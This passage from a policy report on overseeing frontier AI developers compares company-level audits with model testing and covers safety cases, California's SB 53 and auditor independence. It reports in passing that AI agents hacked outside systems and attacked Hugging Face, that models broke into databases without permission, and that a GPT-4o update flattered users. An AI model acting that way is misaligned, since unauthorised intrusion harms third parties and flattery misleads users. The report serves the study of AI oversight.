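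The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they help explain why auditing the company appeals to people who worry about rapid releases. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was releasing models at a rate of nearly thirty a year. Auditing each one separately at AAL-1 would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year in total. Continuous oversight of the whole company might cost less and reveal more. Either approach would be a small expense for a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research.

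### When an audit expires

An audit of a changing company can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A large training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated tools would continuously monitor the behavior of public models, because a developer can change a filter or an instruction at any time.

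Each conclusion would also come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be suspended automatically until auditors had reviewed the change. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes, and the automated tools would detect some unreported ones.

This is stricter than a yearly certificate, but it depends on deciding which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for that in AI. The standard matters because customers would have no use for an audit that lapsed at every small update and would be misled by one that never lapsed.

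### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and an AAL-2 auditor would check most or all of the claims in an AI developer's safety case. A safety case is one way to decide which changes to a model matter, because it links each claim to the conditions under which its evidence was gathered.

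Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model updated eight times in a year, claims at its January launch that Heron cannot break into a well-defended company network, even with its filters off. To test this, testers switched off the filters, wrote their own instructions and gave Heron 60 attempts on a simulated network. All 60 failed. If the attempts were independent and realistic, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%. The evidence depends on three conditions: Heron has no browser or code tools, it uses no more computing per answer than at launch, and later fine-tuning stays below 1% of the original training computation.

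In February, the developer gives Heron bolder standing instructions. The claim is still supported, because the testers had replaced the instructions. It is also still supported after the first round of fine-tuning in March, which used only 0.5%. In April, the developer wants to add a browser and code tools, which would violate the first condition. The claim might still be true, but it would be unsupported, so testers should repeat the attempts with the tools before customers get them.

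Suppose Heron now succeeds in six of the 60 attempts. The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm, so it must argue that its safeguards would stop a customer from using the ability, and support this with tests of the cyber filters and account checks. From then on, loosening a cyber filter would invalidate the safety case, which it would not have done in March.

A developer could automate much of this by having software compare every planned update with the list of conditions. But the list includes only what the team that wrote it thought of. If an outsider published a better way to prompt Heron, the January evidence would be out of date even though the developer had changed nothing. Each claim therefore needs an expiry date as well as conditions, and someone outside the team that wrote it should keep looking for reasons to doubt it.

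### Have developers moved to periodic reports?

Anthropic has partly moved in this direction. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 provides for periodic Risk Reports. The six-monthly updates under the European code and California's quarterly summaries of internal risks are also scheduled by date rather than by release.

Developers have added periodic reports without dropping reports on individual models. OpenAI still publishes a system card with each flagship, and California and New York require a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. Keeping both kinds seems sensible, since a company could release two or three flagships between six-monthly reports. A launch report describes the product people are about to use, and a periodic report can cover models the company never releases.

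Anthropic's new policy also weakened its earlier commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited the company with committing to outside audits but urged it to restore the pause commitments.

### Who would do the checking

Government inspectors have legal powers and can see classified information, but there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has far fewer resources. Inspecting companies as well as testing models would stretch both.

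Federally funded research centres could supply technical staff without the government having to create a new agency. In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that centres such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute assess models under Executive Order 14409. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal covers models' cyber capabilities, not companies' practices, but the same centres could plausibly check a developer's security or the evidence in its safety cases.

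California is trying private verifiers. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until January 2028 to certify the verifiers under SB 813. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide problems could stay out. Illinois went further in July and made annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier developers.

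The US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. The organisation would enforce them itself, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites a precedent in the securities industry, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with the businesses it covers. The danger is that AI companies would end up controlling their regulator. To prevent this, Lawfare proposes designing the organisation's governance carefully and giving the supervising agency real power over it.

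### California's first year

SB 53 is the best American example so far of a law that relies on developers' own promises. The law was meant to produce evidence for later policy through companies' disclosures and the state's checks on them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues.

The first half of that bargain is further along than the second. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials also have to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a company's framework must be. That same year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

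Pho (2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by OpenAI's agents (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines an incident narrowly, so such gaps are likely. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still have no duty to report a serious warning sign.

In November, a report from Newsom's administration recommended much stronger rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would need new law, but they suggest that officials in the state with the most experience of "trust but verify" no longer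 think regulators should start by trusting developers.

### A sound process can still release a dangerous model

The most serious objection to overseeing the developer is that good procedures don't guarantee a good product. The FDA learned from its pilot program that assessing a software company could not replace checking individual devices, and regulators who relied on Boeing's staff missed a dangerous change to the 737 MAX.

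An AAL-2 audit might conclude that the company had repeated its own tests accurately and followed its release procedure. OpenAI could probably have passed such an audit for the GPT-4o update that flattered users, because its release procedure didn't test for sycophancy.

Supporters can reply that auditors would also ask whether the tests were adequate. All four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose include examining at least some models, so this objection is weaker against their proposal than against a law that required only a risk officer and a yearly report.

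### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them and can replace them next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that this could turn audits into a rubber stamp, as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its findings to keep access to the next model.

In other industries, auditors often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. AI has too few frontier developers for such a limit to work easily. A specialist firm that earned equal fees from the five developers with CAISI agreements, and had no other clients, would get 20% of its income from each. It could take on other kinds of work, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

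A 2026 investigation shows how hard it is for evaluators to be independent. METR examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI donated, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but few independent evaluators could have paid for that access, which alone was worth about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit.

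A law could have insurers pay the auditors, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. It could also impose a levy on developers and let a regulator assign the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on a company that spends $1 billion a year would raise $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence about which works best. Rules on disclosure and on moving between jobs at developers and auditors would help, but developers would still choose their own auditors.

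### Rewriting the promises

Auditors often check a company against its own framework, which the company can change. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute studied how openly developers disclose these changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. For eight pairs, the developer had published its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

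Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, who had to act, how binding it was, or something similar. He then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

| Finding | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The account did not clearly identify the change | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| The account did not mention the change even in general terms | 118 of 392 | 30% |
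| An existing commitment became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| The account did not clearly identify a weakening | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| The account did not clearly identify a strengthening | 28 of 54 | 52% |

Anthropic's largest revision, which produced its February 2026 policy, made 86 material changes. The company's account of the changes did not clearly identify 58 of them, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its other revisions, but not for this one. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

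The 75% figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. Some weakenings may also have been sensible corrections to impractical commitments. The study had no second human coder. Language models did the first pass of coding and the reliability checks, and they often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change clearly or only in general terms. Zhu does not claim that developers hid changes on purpose.

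An auditor who reads only a developer's current framework would miss any unannounced changes and judge the developer by the changed version. California requires a large developer to justify material changes to its framework, and the European code requires a changelog. Zhu thinks both let developers describe changes too generally, and proposes that they list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since a company knows what it edited. Auditors could also keep the earlier version and report what changed. A more lasting solution is for a government to set minimum standards that a company can't rewrite, as the California report recommends.

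### Companies below the threshold

A rule for large developers will miss some dangerous models made by small ones, and the choice of threshold affects which ones. SB 53 defines a large developer partly by revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A new company with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would therefore not be subject to the law's heavier duties, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover it.

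Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because cheaper training could let a company far below the $1 billion threshold publish a model that helps people make weapons, and a company that meets the threshold may be in another country. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. A second threshold, such as spending more than $100 million to train one model, would cover some newcomers at their first large training run, but not a small team that alters someone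 else's weights.

### What a test of the model still adds

Testing individual models fills several of these gaps. It can reveal abilities that a company's own procedures missed, and the result doesn't depend on how the company words its promises. A tester can also examine a model from a developer that falls below every threshold, or from a foreign developer that refuses inspection, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2. For an open-weight model, a test before publication is the last chance to find a fault while the developer can still fix it for everyone.

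Inspections and tests also work better together. Suppose a developer makes 30 releases a year, and 2% of them contain a dangerous fault when they are ready to ship. The chance of at least one such release in a year is:

1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 45%

If an audit leads the company to improve its methods and halve the fault rate, the chance falls to 26%. Without an audit, but with a test of each release that catches 70% of the faults, it falls to about 17%. With both, it is about 9%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that faults occur independently and that better methods don't leave only the faults that are hardest to find.

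An audit can also speed up testing. If testers already know which versions exist, how the company trained them and which claims the last update put in doubt, they can test those claims right away.
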